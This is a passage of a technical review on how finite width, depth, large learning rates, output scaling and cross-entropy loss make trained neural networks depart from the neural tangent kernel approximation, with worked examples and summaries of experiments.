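*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) derives both rates for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. The kernel's variance across random initialisations is of order 1/n, where n is the width, so a typical network's kernel differs from the average by about 1/√n. Over a fixed number of training steps, the change in the kernel has a mean of order 1/n and a variance of order 1/n². A single network's kernel therefore also drifts by about 1/n, rather than by larger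 amounts that cancel out in the average. Making a network ten times as wide reduces the drift about tenfold, but reducing the initial gap by the same factor requires a network 100 times as wide.

For nonlinear networks, the 1/n rate depends on a conjecture that Dyer and Gur-Ari proved only in special cases, such as smooth networks with one hidden layer. Their experiments support the conjecture. In networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, a quantity that governs the kernel's initial rate of change fell as n^(−1.03) with ReLU units and n^(−1.01) with tanh units. The drift over 1,024 training steps on two classes of handwritten digits also fell roughly as 1/n.

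The initial gap causes errors in the NTK's predictions but not in those of the linearised copy. In the earlier example of a linear network with one hidden layer, the limiting kernel is 2, and a typical network of width 100 might start at 2.2. Suppose training again has to raise the output from 1 to 2. When the limiting kernel predicts that 37% of the error remains, a kernel fixed at 2.2 leaves 33%, so the NTK overestimates the remaining error by about a tenth. The drift up to that point changes the remaining error by less than half a percent.

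On the training inputs this discrepancy eventually disappears, because both models reach the targets. On a new input x, the linearised model ends at

f₀(x) + Θ̂₀(x, X) Θ̂₀(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for all the training inputs. Multiplying the whole kernel by 1.1 speeds up training but leaves this prediction unchanged. A lasting error on new inputs comes only from changes in the relative sizes of the kernel's entries.

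Finite steps add another error. A gradient step changes the output by a term proportional to the learning rate η, plus terms in η², η³ and so on. For linear networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari show that at a fixed η these higher-order terms are of order 1/n on average.

### The expansion in powers of 1/n

To calculate the drift, one needs the rate at which the kernel changes, and then the rate at which that rate changes. Dyer and Gur-Ari define a sequence of functions that starts with O₁ = f and O₂ = Θ̂, the empirical kernel. Each later one is the derivative of the one before it along the gradient of the output at one more input:

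O_{s+1}(x₁, …, x_{s+1}) = ∇O_s(x₁, …, x_s) · ∇f(x_{s+1})

Under gradient flow on squared loss, with time measured so that η = 1,

dO_s/dt = −Σ_i O_{s+1}(…, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

The output changes at a rate set by the kernel, the kernel at a rate set by O₃, O₃ at a rate set by O₄, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019) derived the same chain of equations in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*.

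The chain is useful because its later members are small. On average, O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n, and O₅ and O₆ of order 1/n². In the linear example, where K is the kernel, one can work them out exactly: O₃ = 4f/n, O₄ = 4K/n, O₅ = 16f/n² and O₆ = 16K/n². To get the drift to order 1/n, it is enough to drop O₅ and everything after it. If r(t) = e^(−Θ̂₀t)(f₀ − y) is the error that remains in the linearised model at time t, the leading correction to the kernel is

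Θ̂_t(x, x′) − Θ̂₀(x, x′) ≈ −Σ_i O₃(x, x′, x_i) ∫₀ᵗ r_i(s) ds + Σ_{i,j} O₄(x, x′, x_i, x_j) ∫₀ᵗ r_i(s) ∫₀ˢ r_j(u) du ds

with O₃ and O₄ taken at initialisation. Putting this kernel back into the equation for f gives the correction to the output. Dyer and Gur-Ari compared these predictions with networks trained on ten images from each of two classes of digits, and the predictions followed the measured change in the kernel.

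The targets affect the drift through r. In the linear example, when the output has to rise from 1 to 2, the O₃ term contributes 2/n of the 3/n drift and the O₄ term contributes the other 1/n. If the output has to rise from 1 to 11, the initial error is ten times larger, which makes the O₃ term ten times larger, the O₄ term 100 times larger, and the total drift 120/n. The typical initial gap is still 2/√n, so the drift is now the larger of the two errors at any width below about 3,600. The initial gap still dominates in wide enough networks, but the width required depends on how far the output has to move.

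The integrals grow with training time for as long as some error remains. Over all of training, an error component with eigenvalue λ contributes 1/λ to the O₃ term and 1/(2λ²) to the O₄ term. All else equal, a component with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes 100 times as much to the O₃ term and 10,000 times as much to the O₄ term as one with eigenvalue 1. The parts of the target that the network learns slowly therefore tend to change the kernel most.

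Huang and Yau turned the chain into theorems for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the kernel changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/n. The factor of t appears because O₃ itself grows while O₄ acts on it. They also bounded the error from cutting the chain short. Cutting it at the kernel gives the linearised model. For a loss averaged over m examples, the distance between the two vectors of training outputs is then at most of order

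(1 + t) t √m · min(t, m/λ) / n

where λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. This is a faster rate in n than the 1/√n of Lee and colleagues' theorem, but it holds only up to a time limit, which grows no faster than about n^(1/3). Doubling the width halves the bound, while doubling the training time can multiply it by eight. Keeping O₃ and O₄ in the calculation multiplies the bound by roughly t²/n, so the extra terms are guaranteed to help only while t is well below √n.

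More data lengthens training. When the loss is an average, Huang and Yau guarantee a good fit after a time of about m/λ, times a logarithm. Their bound on the error is then of order m^(7/2)/(λ³n), up to logarithms. With ten times as many examples and the same λ, the network would have to be about 3,200 times as wide to keep the same guarantee, and wider still if λ also fell. This is an upper bound, so the true error may grow far more slowly. Huang and Yau also show that the training loss falls exponentially if the width is of order (m/λ)³, up to logarithms, whereas earlier work on deep networks needed the fourth power.

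### Why depth matters

All of these estimates hide the depth in their constants. In a deep network, small random variations in successive layers multiply. Consider a ReLU network whose initial weights have variance 2/n, the value that keeps the average size of the activations constant from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by a random factor, which is an average over n units. A unit's contribution has mean 1 and variance 5, so the factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n, and the mean of its square is 1 + 5/n. After d layers, the product of the factors still has mean 1, but the mean of its square is

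(1 + 5/n)^d ≈ e^(5d/n)

This spread carries over to the kernel. The kernel's value at a single input is a sum over layers. Each term contains the squared length of the activations entering the layer times the squared length of the gradient coming back to it. The activations have passed through all the earlier layers and the gradient through all the later ones, so each term is a product of about d random factors.

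Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for ReLU networks of depth d and width n with this initialisation, the ratio of the kernel's mean square to its squared mean at one input lies between two constant multiples of e^(5d/n). If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. When layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces d/n, so one layer of 10 units contributes as much as 100 layers of 1,000 units.

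Depth also increases the drift. For one gradient step on a single example, Hanin and Nica found an average relative change in the kernel of order

η · d²/(n n₀) · e^(5d/n)

where n₀ is the input dimension. Part of this growth comes from comparing networks at the same learning rate. The kernel itself grows in proportion to d, so the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/d. With that adjustment, the change per step depends on depth and width only through d/n.

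*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) concludes that successive terms in the finite-width expansion shrink in proportion to d/n, the ratio of depth to width, rather than 1/n. When this ratio is small but not zero, the first correction describes the trained network accurately. The usual infinite-width limit holds depth fixed, so the ratio is zero and the limit describes networks that are effectively shallow. With residual connections, the description stays accurate at higher ratios.

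Hanin and Nica note that gradient training of fully connected ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless the depth-to-width ratio d/n is fairly small. They conjecture that in some middle range of d/n, a network is stable enough to train but its kernel still adapts to the data.

### Two depths at the same width

Hanin and Nica's bounds contain unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate the spread for a particular network. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found exact expressions for the spread in ReLU networks as depth and width grow together. They write the variance of the initial weights as σ²/n and distinguish three cases by the value of σ². Gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers when σ² is below 2 (the ordered phase) and grow when it is above 2 (the chaotic phase). The border, σ² = 2, is called the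 "edge of chaos".

The table applies their expressions to two networks whose width and input dimension are both 500. It gives the standard deviation of the kernel at one input as a percentage of its mean. The values for 10 layers are rougher because the expressions assume great depth.

| Initial weights | 10 layers (d/n = 0.02) | 100 layers (d/n = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| σ² below 2 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
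| σ² = 2 | 22% | 79% |
| σ² above 2 | 28% | 106% |

At σ² = 2, the 100-layer network would need 5,000 units per layer to bring the spread back down to 22%. If its depth also increased to 1,000 layers, the spread would stay at 79%. So at the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, more width does not reduce the spread if depth grows in proportion.

In the ordered phase, widening helps at a fixed ratio because only the last few layers matter. At σ² = 1, the gradient's squared length halves with each layer it passes back through. The kernel comes mainly from the bias weights, the constants added to each unit's sum, and the last three layers supply about 88% of the average total of these contributions. Extra layers at the bottom therefore add almost nothing to the kernel or its randomness. Some spread remains at finite width, and Seleznova and Kutyniok found that it rises as σ² approaches 2.

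Multiplying the output by a large constant, as in Chizat and colleagues' lazy training, does not remove this randomness, because it leaves the kernel's relative spread at initialisation unchanged. A deep network could therefore stay close to its own linearised model even if the infinite-width kernel predicts its behaviour badly. In the chaotic phase, the constant would have to grow exponentially with depth even to keep the kernel fixed.

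### Experiments across depth, width and initial weights

In the earlier *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) measured both errors in fully connected networks. They measured the initial spread of the NTK over 200 random initialisations for each combination of depth and weight variance, at widths of 50, 100, 200 and 500, with ReLU and tanh units. In the ordered phase, the kernel varied little between initialisations at any depth, and it varied less as the width grew. In the chaotic phase, its spread grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, d/n, and in the deepest networks the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Near the border between the phases, the standard deviation stayed well below the mean even in very deep networks. Shallow networks had little spread at any weight variance, so agreement with the NTK in shallow networks is weak evidence about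 deep ones.

For the drift, they trained networks of width 128, 256 and 512 on 128 images of handwritten digits, using squared loss and gradient descent on the whole set with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Training stopped when the loss had levelled off, or after 100,000 steps. They then divided the size of the change in the kernel matrix by its initial size:

- In the ordered phase, the relative change was small at every depth.
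- In the chaotic phase, it was large and grew with depth, and in deep networks much of it came early in training.
- Near the border, it was larger than in the ordered phase but well below 1, even in deep networks.

Wider networks generally changed less, but the contrast between the phases remained at all three widths.

Most of the 20-layer networks in the ordered phase never reached a low training loss, so their stable kernels are weaker evidence for the kernel theory, even though this phase looks like its best case. With depth, the kernel's entries for different inputs become nearly equal, which makes the smallest eigenvalues tiny and training very slow. The networks that trained for the most steps tended to have the smallest kernel changes, so the number of steps is a poor guide to drift when the initial weights differ. The sizes of O₃ and O₄ also differ between these networks.

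Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) prove that as depth and width grow together, the relative change in the kernel from the first gradient step tends to zero in the ordered phase but becomes infinite in the chaotic phase at a constant learning rate. They also trained networks with 20 layers of 300 units on handwritten digits using Adam, with σ² at 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2. The kernels gradually developed a block structure, with larger values for pairs of images from the same class, and they report that the kernel changed appreciably even in the ordered phase. A kernel that barely changes in the first step may therefore still change a good deal over thousands of epochs.

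### Calculating the corrections

Dyer and Gur-Ari's method gives the power of n in a correction but not its coefficient. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) give the coefficients for fully connected networks in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They use Feynman diagrams, which are graphs that physicists use to keep track of the terms in a long calculation. Each diagram represents one term in a correction to the kernel, and a set of rules determines which diagrams can occur at a given order in 1/n and how to turn each into a formula. The resulting recursion gives the corrections layer by layer.

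Guillen and colleagues computed the 1/n correction to the average kernel at the fourth layer of networks with GeLU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They compared the corrected kernel with the average over 100,000 randomly initialised networks at each width. The two matched closely from a width of about 20, where the infinite-width value was still visibly off. This accuracy applies to the average kernel, but the kernel of a single network of width 20 still deviates randomly from that average by an amount of order 1/√n.

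The average kernel can be exact while individual networks vary widely. Guillen and colleagues prove that for the ReLU and similar nonlinearities, the average kernel at a single input equals its infinite-width value at every width. The 100-layer network in the table has a spread of 79% around that exact average. For pairs of different inputs, the average does need a finite-width correction.

They also prove that the weight variance that prevents exponential growth with depth at infinite width (σ² = 2 for the ReLU) prevents it in the kernel's statistics at every order in 1/n. This is compatible with Hanin and Nica's factor of e^(5d/n), which expands in powers of 1/n as 1 + 5d/n + 25d²/(2n²) + … Each term grows only as a power of d, although the sum grows exponentially. A few terms are enough when d/n is small, but a deep, narrow network needs many.

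The same rules cover the higher derivatives that determine the drift during training. Guillen and colleagues' experiments, however, test only networks at initialisation.

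## Theory for large learning rates, other scalings and cross-entropy loss

Widening a network shrinks the finite-width errors only while training meets the conditions of Lee and colleagues' theorem. A learning rate above the theorem's threshold can take a network of any width out of the kernel regime, sometimes within a dozen steps. Scaling the layers differently can keep even an infinitely wide network nonlinear. Training with cross-entropy loss also lacks the finite endpoint that the proof for squared loss relies on.

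### Learning rates above the threshold

The linearised model diverges once the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Real networks often survive such rates. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained why with the same two-layer linear network as in the earlier example,

f = (1/√n) Σ u_i v_i

but with a target of 0. The squared loss is f²/2, so a gradient step subtracts ηf v_i/√n from u_i and ηf u_i/√n from v_i. The new output is

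f′ = (1/√n) Σ (u_i − ηf v_i/√n)(v_i − ηf u_i/√n)

Multiplying out gives three kinds of term. The products of old weights add up to f. The products of an old weight and a change add up to −ηλf, where λ = (1/n) Σ (u_i² + v_i²) is the kernel. The products of two changes add up to η²f³/n. Squaring the new weights gives the new kernel in the same way, and the result is a pair of exact equations:

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

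λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Without the terms in 1/n, these equations describe the linearised model, in which λ is fixed and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ. At finite width, the outcome depends on where ηλ starts:

- If ηλ is below 2, each step shrinks f. The terms in 1/n stay small, and λ changes by only about 1/n over the whole of training. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.
- If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f changes sign and grows at each step. Each step also lowers λ, by a negligible amount at first but by an amount of order one when f has grown to about √n. Once ηλ is below 2, f shrinks and training converges. This is the catapult phase.
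- If ηλ is above 4, λ rises as f grows, and the loss diverges.

In the middle range, f cannot grow forever, because that would make λ negative, and λ is a sum of squares. While ηλ is above 2, f also cannot settle at zero, because any small remaining error would grow again.

### The same catapult at two widths

Suppose f starts at 1, λ starts at 2 and η is 1.5, so ηλ starts at 3. The table shows the values the two equations give at widths of 100 and 10,000.

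| Step | f, n = 100 | λ, n = 100 | f, n = 10,000 | λ, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.99 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.69 | −7.98 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.93 | 15.8 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −30.4 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 52.2 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −56.7 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10.2 | 0.26 |
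| 9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 6.5 | 0.20 |

After a few more steps, the kernel of the wider network also settles near 0.15. Making the network 100 times as wide delays the fall by three or four steps and makes the loss spike about 100 times as high, but does not make the kernel any more stable.

A change of units shows why. If g = f/√n, the equations become

g′ = g(1 − ηλ + η²g²)

λ′ = λ + ηg²(ηλ − 4)

and the width has dropped out. It affects only the starting value of g, which is 0.1 for the narrower network and 0.01 for the wider one. Since g roughly doubles in size at each early step, the wider network needs between three and four extra steps to catch up. The final kernel does vary somewhat with width (it is about 0.125 at n = 200), but it does not return towards 2 as n grows.

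The weights also move far from initialisation. The kernel here is the squared length of the weight vector divided by n, so when it falls from 2 to 0.15, the vector shrinks to about 27% of its initial length. The relative distance from initialisation must therefore be at least 73% at both widths. At n = 10,000, bringing the output from 1 to 0 with a small learning rate would take a relative distance of only 0.5%, so the large rate moves the weights more than 140 times as far to fit the same target.

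### Why the usual limit misses the catapult

Most infinite-width theorems fix the number of training steps and then let the width grow. In this example, after five steps the linearised model outputs (−2)⁵ = −32 and the network of width 10,000 outputs −30.4. A wider network would be closer to −32. After ten steps, the linearised model has reached 1,024, but the network of width 10,000 has come back down to 4.6.

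For any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network matches its linearised copy, but only because both are blowing up. At any fixed width n, the two eventually separate, here after about log₂√n steps, which is only 20 steps for a network a trillion units wide. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore let the number of steps grow in proportion to log n as the width increases, and the catapult still occurs in that limit. According to the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the boundary between the two kinds of training becomes sharper as networks widen, much like a phase transition in physics.

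The corrections in powers of 1/n are useful only when each term is smaller than the one before. Above the threshold, all the terms are of similar size when f reaches √n, so no finite number of them describes the catapult.

Yang and Hu see no conflict with their theory of infinite width, which covers only training times that do not depend on n. They argue that this is the relevant case because a fixed amount of compute is better used to train a larger model for a shorter time. This argument is reasonable for training times that grow quickly with width, but it is weaker for a catapult, which needs only a few dozen steps at any feasible width.

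### Catapults in larger networks

The equations are exact only for the small linear network, so Lewkowycz and colleagues treated the two thresholds as predictions and tested them on deep networks trained with squared loss and SGD. The first threshold, 2/λ, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, matched the experiments well. It was 6.25 for a ReLU network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and 0.18 for a Wide ResNet, a residual convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image set. At learning rates below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Above it, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue ended below 2/η, though in the Wide ResNet it first increased for a while.

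The second threshold, 4/λ, was too low for ReLU networks, which trained successfully at rates up to about 12/λ. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU units reduce the curvature in some additional way.

For a fixed number of steps, the most accurate networks always had learning rates above 2/λ. This comparison favours large rates, since a network with a tiny rate has hardly moved from its starting point when training stops. When Lewkowycz and colleagues instead trained every network with the same product of learning rate and number of steps, the Wide ResNet still did best above the threshold, but a plain convolutional network was about equally accurate at all rates up to the maximum. A catapult therefore does not always improve accuracy, but many of the best-performing networks went through one, and a linearisation around θ₀ cannot describe them.

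The network can become linear again afterwards, around a different point. In the small example, the kernel stops changing once f is small again. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 images of digits. A copy linearised at step 10 reached the same accuracy as the full network at learning rates up to about 4/λ, though they did not compare individual outputs.

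The experiments by Lewkowycz and colleagues leave out much of ordinary practice, including momentum and softmax classifiers. Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier steps to each new one, raises the learning rate at which a linear model diverges, so any catapult should begin at a higher rate. For deep linear networks with two classes, *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a catapult under logistic and exponential losses that depends on whether the data are separable. Its theory does not extend to nonlinear networks.

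### The scale of the output

Small learning rates do not guarantee linearity either, because it also depends on the scale of the output. A model with a single weight is enough to show how the large constant α of Chizat and colleagues leads to lazy training. Let h(w) = w² − 1, start at w = 1, where h is zero, and train the scaled output αh to reach 1. The slope of h is 2, so the linearised model moves w by 1/(2α). At that point the real output is

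α((1 + 1/(2α))² − 1) = 1 + 1/(4α)

The linearisation is off by 0.25 when α = 1 and by 0.0025 when α = 100. With a large α, the weight moves so little that the curve is nearly straight over that distance.

Chizat and colleagues proved this for smooth models trained by gradient flow with the loss divided by α². If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time both the distance from initialisation and the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearisation are at most of order 1/α. For squared loss and other strongly convex losses, both bounds also hold over unlimited time if the linearised model can fit every training target. Cross-entropy is not strongly convex, because it flattens out as the logits grow.

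The output has to start near zero because α would otherwise magnify the initial error. Subtracting the initial function from the model achieves this, as does pairing each hidden unit with an identical one whose output weight has the opposite sign. Large initial weights can have the same effect as a large α, and this can go unnoticed. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, making all the weights ten times larger makes the output 100 times larger, which pushes the network towards the lazy regime.

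A small enough scale has the opposite effect, even in a very wide network. Suppose the two-layer linear network has a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n, with a larger learning rate to compensate, and its output has to rise from about 0 to 1. The kernel is proportional to the average of u_i² + v_i², which rises under gradient flow from 2 to √8 (about 2.83), an increase of 41% at every width. With the factor 1/√n, the same change in output raises the kernel of a network of width 10,000 by only 0.005%.

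For a general factor s(n) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues show that the ratio in their condition for lazy training is at most of order

1/√n + 1/(n s(n))

This goes to zero whenever s(n) shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so lazy training is not special to the factor 1/√n.

They also trained networks with each factor on data from a "teacher" network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. With a factor of 1/√n, the trained networks generalised poorly as the width increased, while with 1/n their test loss stayed fairly close to zero.

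In further experiments on CIFAR-10, they raised α from 1 to 10⁷ in a convolutional network called VGG-11. Its accuracy dropped and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network had become effectively linear. Versions with seven or eight times the usual number of channels gave these results:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
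| VGG-11, α = 10⁷ | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, α = 10⁷ | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks could not fit their training data in the time allowed, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a poorly conditioned kernel. The gap in test accuracy therefore reflects slow training as well as the lack of feature learning. Other linear methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84% on the same images, so linear models can do better than these figures suggest. The figures do show that the standard networks were far from linear, even though they were several times wider than usual.

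### Which scalings allow feature learning

Deep networks have more possible scalings than a single factor in front of the output can describe. Yang and Hu considered all scalings in which each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial variance and the overall learning rate are powers of the width n. They excluded unstable scalings, where activations or outputs blow up with width, and trivial ones, where the function never changes. For the rest, they defined r so that training changes the last hidden layer's activations by about n^(−r). In the infinite-width limit, the network learns features if r is zero and follows a fixed kernel if r is positive. They proved that every stable, nontrivial scaling does exactly one of these.

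The proof assumes a fixed number of SGD steps and either a tanh or a smoothed ReLU activation. Some assumption about the activation is necessary, because in a linear network with one hidden layer, if only the first layer trains, the hidden activations can change substantially while the output still follows a fixed kernel. Whether changing features imply nonlinear training therefore depends on the architecture.

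The standard parameterisation has r = ½ at a learning rate of 1/n. Yang and Hu show why it cannot use a larger rate with a linear network that has two hidden layers, f = V W h. Here h is the first hidden layer, with entries of order one, W is an n × n matrix, and V is the row of output weights. The entries of V and W have variance 1/n. Suppose only W trains, for one step on one example, and let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The step changes the second hidden layer and the output by

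Δ(Wh) = −ηχ (h · h) Vᵀ

Δf = −ηχ (V · V)(h · h)

V · V is about 1, but h · h has n terms of order one, so the output changes by about ηχn. At a width of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, an error of χ = 1 would change the output by about 1,000. To keep the output bounded as n grows, η must shrink as 1/n. The second hidden layer then changes by a multiple of V, whose entries are of size 1/√n, so its features are fixed in the limit.

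A learning rate of 1/√n would change the hidden layer by order one, but it would also change the output by about √n. μP avoids this by dividing the output by √n, so that a constant learning rate changes both the output and the second hidden layer by order one.

The first layer needs a separate correction, because the gradient that reaches it has entries of order only 1/n. μP multiplies this layer's weights by √n, which makes each step change its activations n times as much. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable scaling in their family that updates every layer as much as possible and also lets changes in the last hidden layer affect the output through the output layer's initial weights. One consequence is that the network's initial output tends to zero as its width grows, and they show that this holds for every feature-learning limit in the family.

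A kernel limit also makes pretraining much less useful. Pretraining often means training a network on one task, then replacing its output layer and training the new one on the same hidden features for another task. The function the new layer learns depends only on the inner products between the features of different inputs. In the kernel limit these are the same as at initialisation, so training on the first task doesn't affect the second. A commenter on the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* objected that combinations of many hidden units could change even if no single unit does. The post's author agreed that some do, such as the one the old output layer computes. But this is one direction among n, and it contributes vanishingly little to the inner products.

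Yang and Hu tested the difference on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The infinitely wide μP network did better on word analogies than both the NTK and networks of finite width, and the finite μP networks approached its performance as they widened. The infinite μP network's vectors for American cities and states formed separate groups, while the NTK's were essentially random. In image classification using networks with two hidden layers and squared loss, the largest workable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterisation and stayed constant under μP. A μP network also approaches an infinite-width limit as it widens, but that limit is not linear in the weights. Infinite width therefore implies linearity only if the scaling of the layers and the learning rate also lead to the kernel regime.

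### Why cross-entropy pushes the weights away

Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits if the labels are one-hot, which means that they give the correct class a probability of exactly 1. For two classes and a single logit f, the loss on an example of the positive class is ln(1 + e^(−f)). If the kernel stays at λ, gradient flow raises the logit at the rate

df/dt = λ/(1 + e^f)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The rate is always positive, so f grows without limit, roughly as ln(λt). With λ = 2 and a start at zero, the logit reaches 5 at t = 76, 10 at about t = 11,000 and 20 at about t = 240 million. In the linearised model, the distance from initialisation is f/√λ, so it grows without limit as well.

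Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, turned this into a theorem about fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width. Their argument is by contradiction. Suppose the empirical kernel stayed close to the NTK for all time. Its smallest eigenvalue on the training set would then stay above some positive constant, which would drive every training logit to infinity. Logits can only become infinite if some weights do too, and this would make the kernel infinite, contradicting the assumption that it stayed close to the NTK. At some point in training, the two kernels must therefore differ, for some pair of inputs, by at least

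λ_min/(2m²)

where λ_min is the NTK's smallest eigenvalue on the m training examples. The bound does not depend on the width. For squared loss, by contrast, the largest difference over all of training tends to zero as the network widens.

For 60,000 training images, the guaranteed difference is less than a billionth of λ_min. Yu and colleagues also leave open whether the kernel goes to infinity, because they prove that it does only under the assumption that they then refute.

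The theorem also does not specify when the kernels separate, which may be extremely late. In the two-layer linear network with the factor 1/√n, if the kernel starts at 2 and the output at zero, the kernel doubles only when the logit reaches √(3n), which is about 17 at n = 100 and 173 at n = 10,000. Logits grow so slowly that the narrower network reaches this point at around t = 10 million, and the wider one only after t = 10⁷⁴. For a fixed training time, widening the network still brings it into the kernel regime, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

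In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the kernel changed much sooner. They placed six points evenly around a circle, with alternating labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs kept growing at all six points, and the kernel moved visibly away from its initial shape. The kernel values of three images also moved visibly from their initial values when a four-layer network of width 500 learned to tell odd digits from even ones over 100,000 epochs. The kernel probably changed sooner because these tasks are harder than fitting a single example. Separating neighbouring points with opposite labels uses directions in which the kernel has small eigenvalues, so the weights have to move further. Each task was trained at only one width, so the experiments don't show how much a wider network would have delayed the change.

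### Keeping a classifier close to its linearised copy

If the trouble is that the loss has no finite minimum, giving it one should help. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that it does, in either of two ways. One is to add a penalty on the distance from initialisation, so that training minimises

cross-entropy + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖²

with β above zero. The other is label smoothing, which replaces one-hot labels with targets that give every class some probability. With two classes and a target of 0.95, for example, the best logit is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

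The theorem covers gradient flow in the NTK parameterisation, with smooth nonlinearities and the softmax counted as part of the loss. For a wide enough network, with high probability over the initial weights, the gap between its logits and those of its linearised copy stays below a constant times

(log n)^c/√n

at every input in a bounded region and at all times, where c depends only on the architecture. The copy trains on the same objective, including any penalty. With label smoothing and one logit per class, the guarantee applies to the differences between logits, which is enough to determine the probabilities.

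The penalty adds curvature β to the loss in every direction in weight space. The cross-entropy contributes curvature that is never negative, and the network contributes curvature that may be negative but is at most of order 1/√n in size, up to logarithmic factors. In a wide enough network the total curvature is therefore at least β/2, so the gradient decays exponentially and the weights stay within a distance proportional to 1/β of their initial values. In the single-example model above, with λ = 2 and β = 0.01, the logit stops at about 3.9, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 98%.

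When β is small, the proof's bound on the gap grows as fast as 1/β³, so halving β could require a network about 64 times as wide for the same guarantee. Label smoothing has a similar problem, because the required width grows as a constant in the proof shrinks. That constant scales as e^(−K₀/p), where K₀ bounds the initial loss and p is the smallest target probability. Even for one example with an initial loss of 0.69 and p = 0.05, it is about one millionth.

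Plenk and colleagues repeated the test on odd and even digits with a four-layer network. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it levelled off, but only after moving noticeably from its initial value, so the network did not stay in the kernel regime. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was far narrower than the proof would suggest is necessary.

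With the penalty, there is also an equation for the final logits in the infinite-width limit:

g(x) = f₀(x) − (1/β) Σ_i Θ(x, x_i)(softmax(g(x_i)) − p_i)

Here Θ is the NTK and p_i is the vector of target probabilities for training example i. Once one has solved for g on the training inputs, the equation gives its value at any other input. Plenk and colleagues used the equation to calculate how predictions vary with the random initial weights. On a one-dimensional problem with three classes, the result closely matched an ensemble of networks they trained separately.

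Ordinary weight decay is not a substitute for this penalty, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards θ₀. Plenk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under gradient flow, weight decay drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero. Their theorem assumes infinitesimal steps, so it does not rule out a catapult at large learning rates.

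## Measured distance from initialisation at different widths

Several groups have measured how far trained networks end up from their initial weights. Some found that this distance shrinks with width, and others found that it stays the same. Differences in how the groups measured distance, how they scaled the initial weights and the learning rate with width, and when they stopped training explain most of the disagreement.

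### Training at the prescribed rate

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They ran gradient descent for 2¹⁷ steps (about 131,000) at a learning rate of 1.0, in the NTK parameterisation. For each weight matrix, they divided the length of its change by its initial length. As the width n increased, this relative distance fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the matrices between hidden layers.

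The two rates differ because the matrices have different sizes. In the NTK parameterisation, every initial weight has a variance of one, so a matrix's initial length is about the square root of its number of weights. This is about n for an n × n matrix and about 28√n for the first layer, which has 784 inputs, one per pixel. Multiplying the measured trends by these lengths gives an absolute distance that is roughly constant for every layer as the network widens, which is consistent with the theorem for this parameterisation.

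The hidden matrices contain most of the weights, so the relative distance of the whole network from its initialisation also falls as about 1/n. This overall figure hides the slower decline in the first and last layers. Making the network 100 times wider reduces the relative distance by a factor of 100 for a hidden matrix, but only by a factor of 10 for the first and last layers.

### Ordinary training, stopped at a fixed loss

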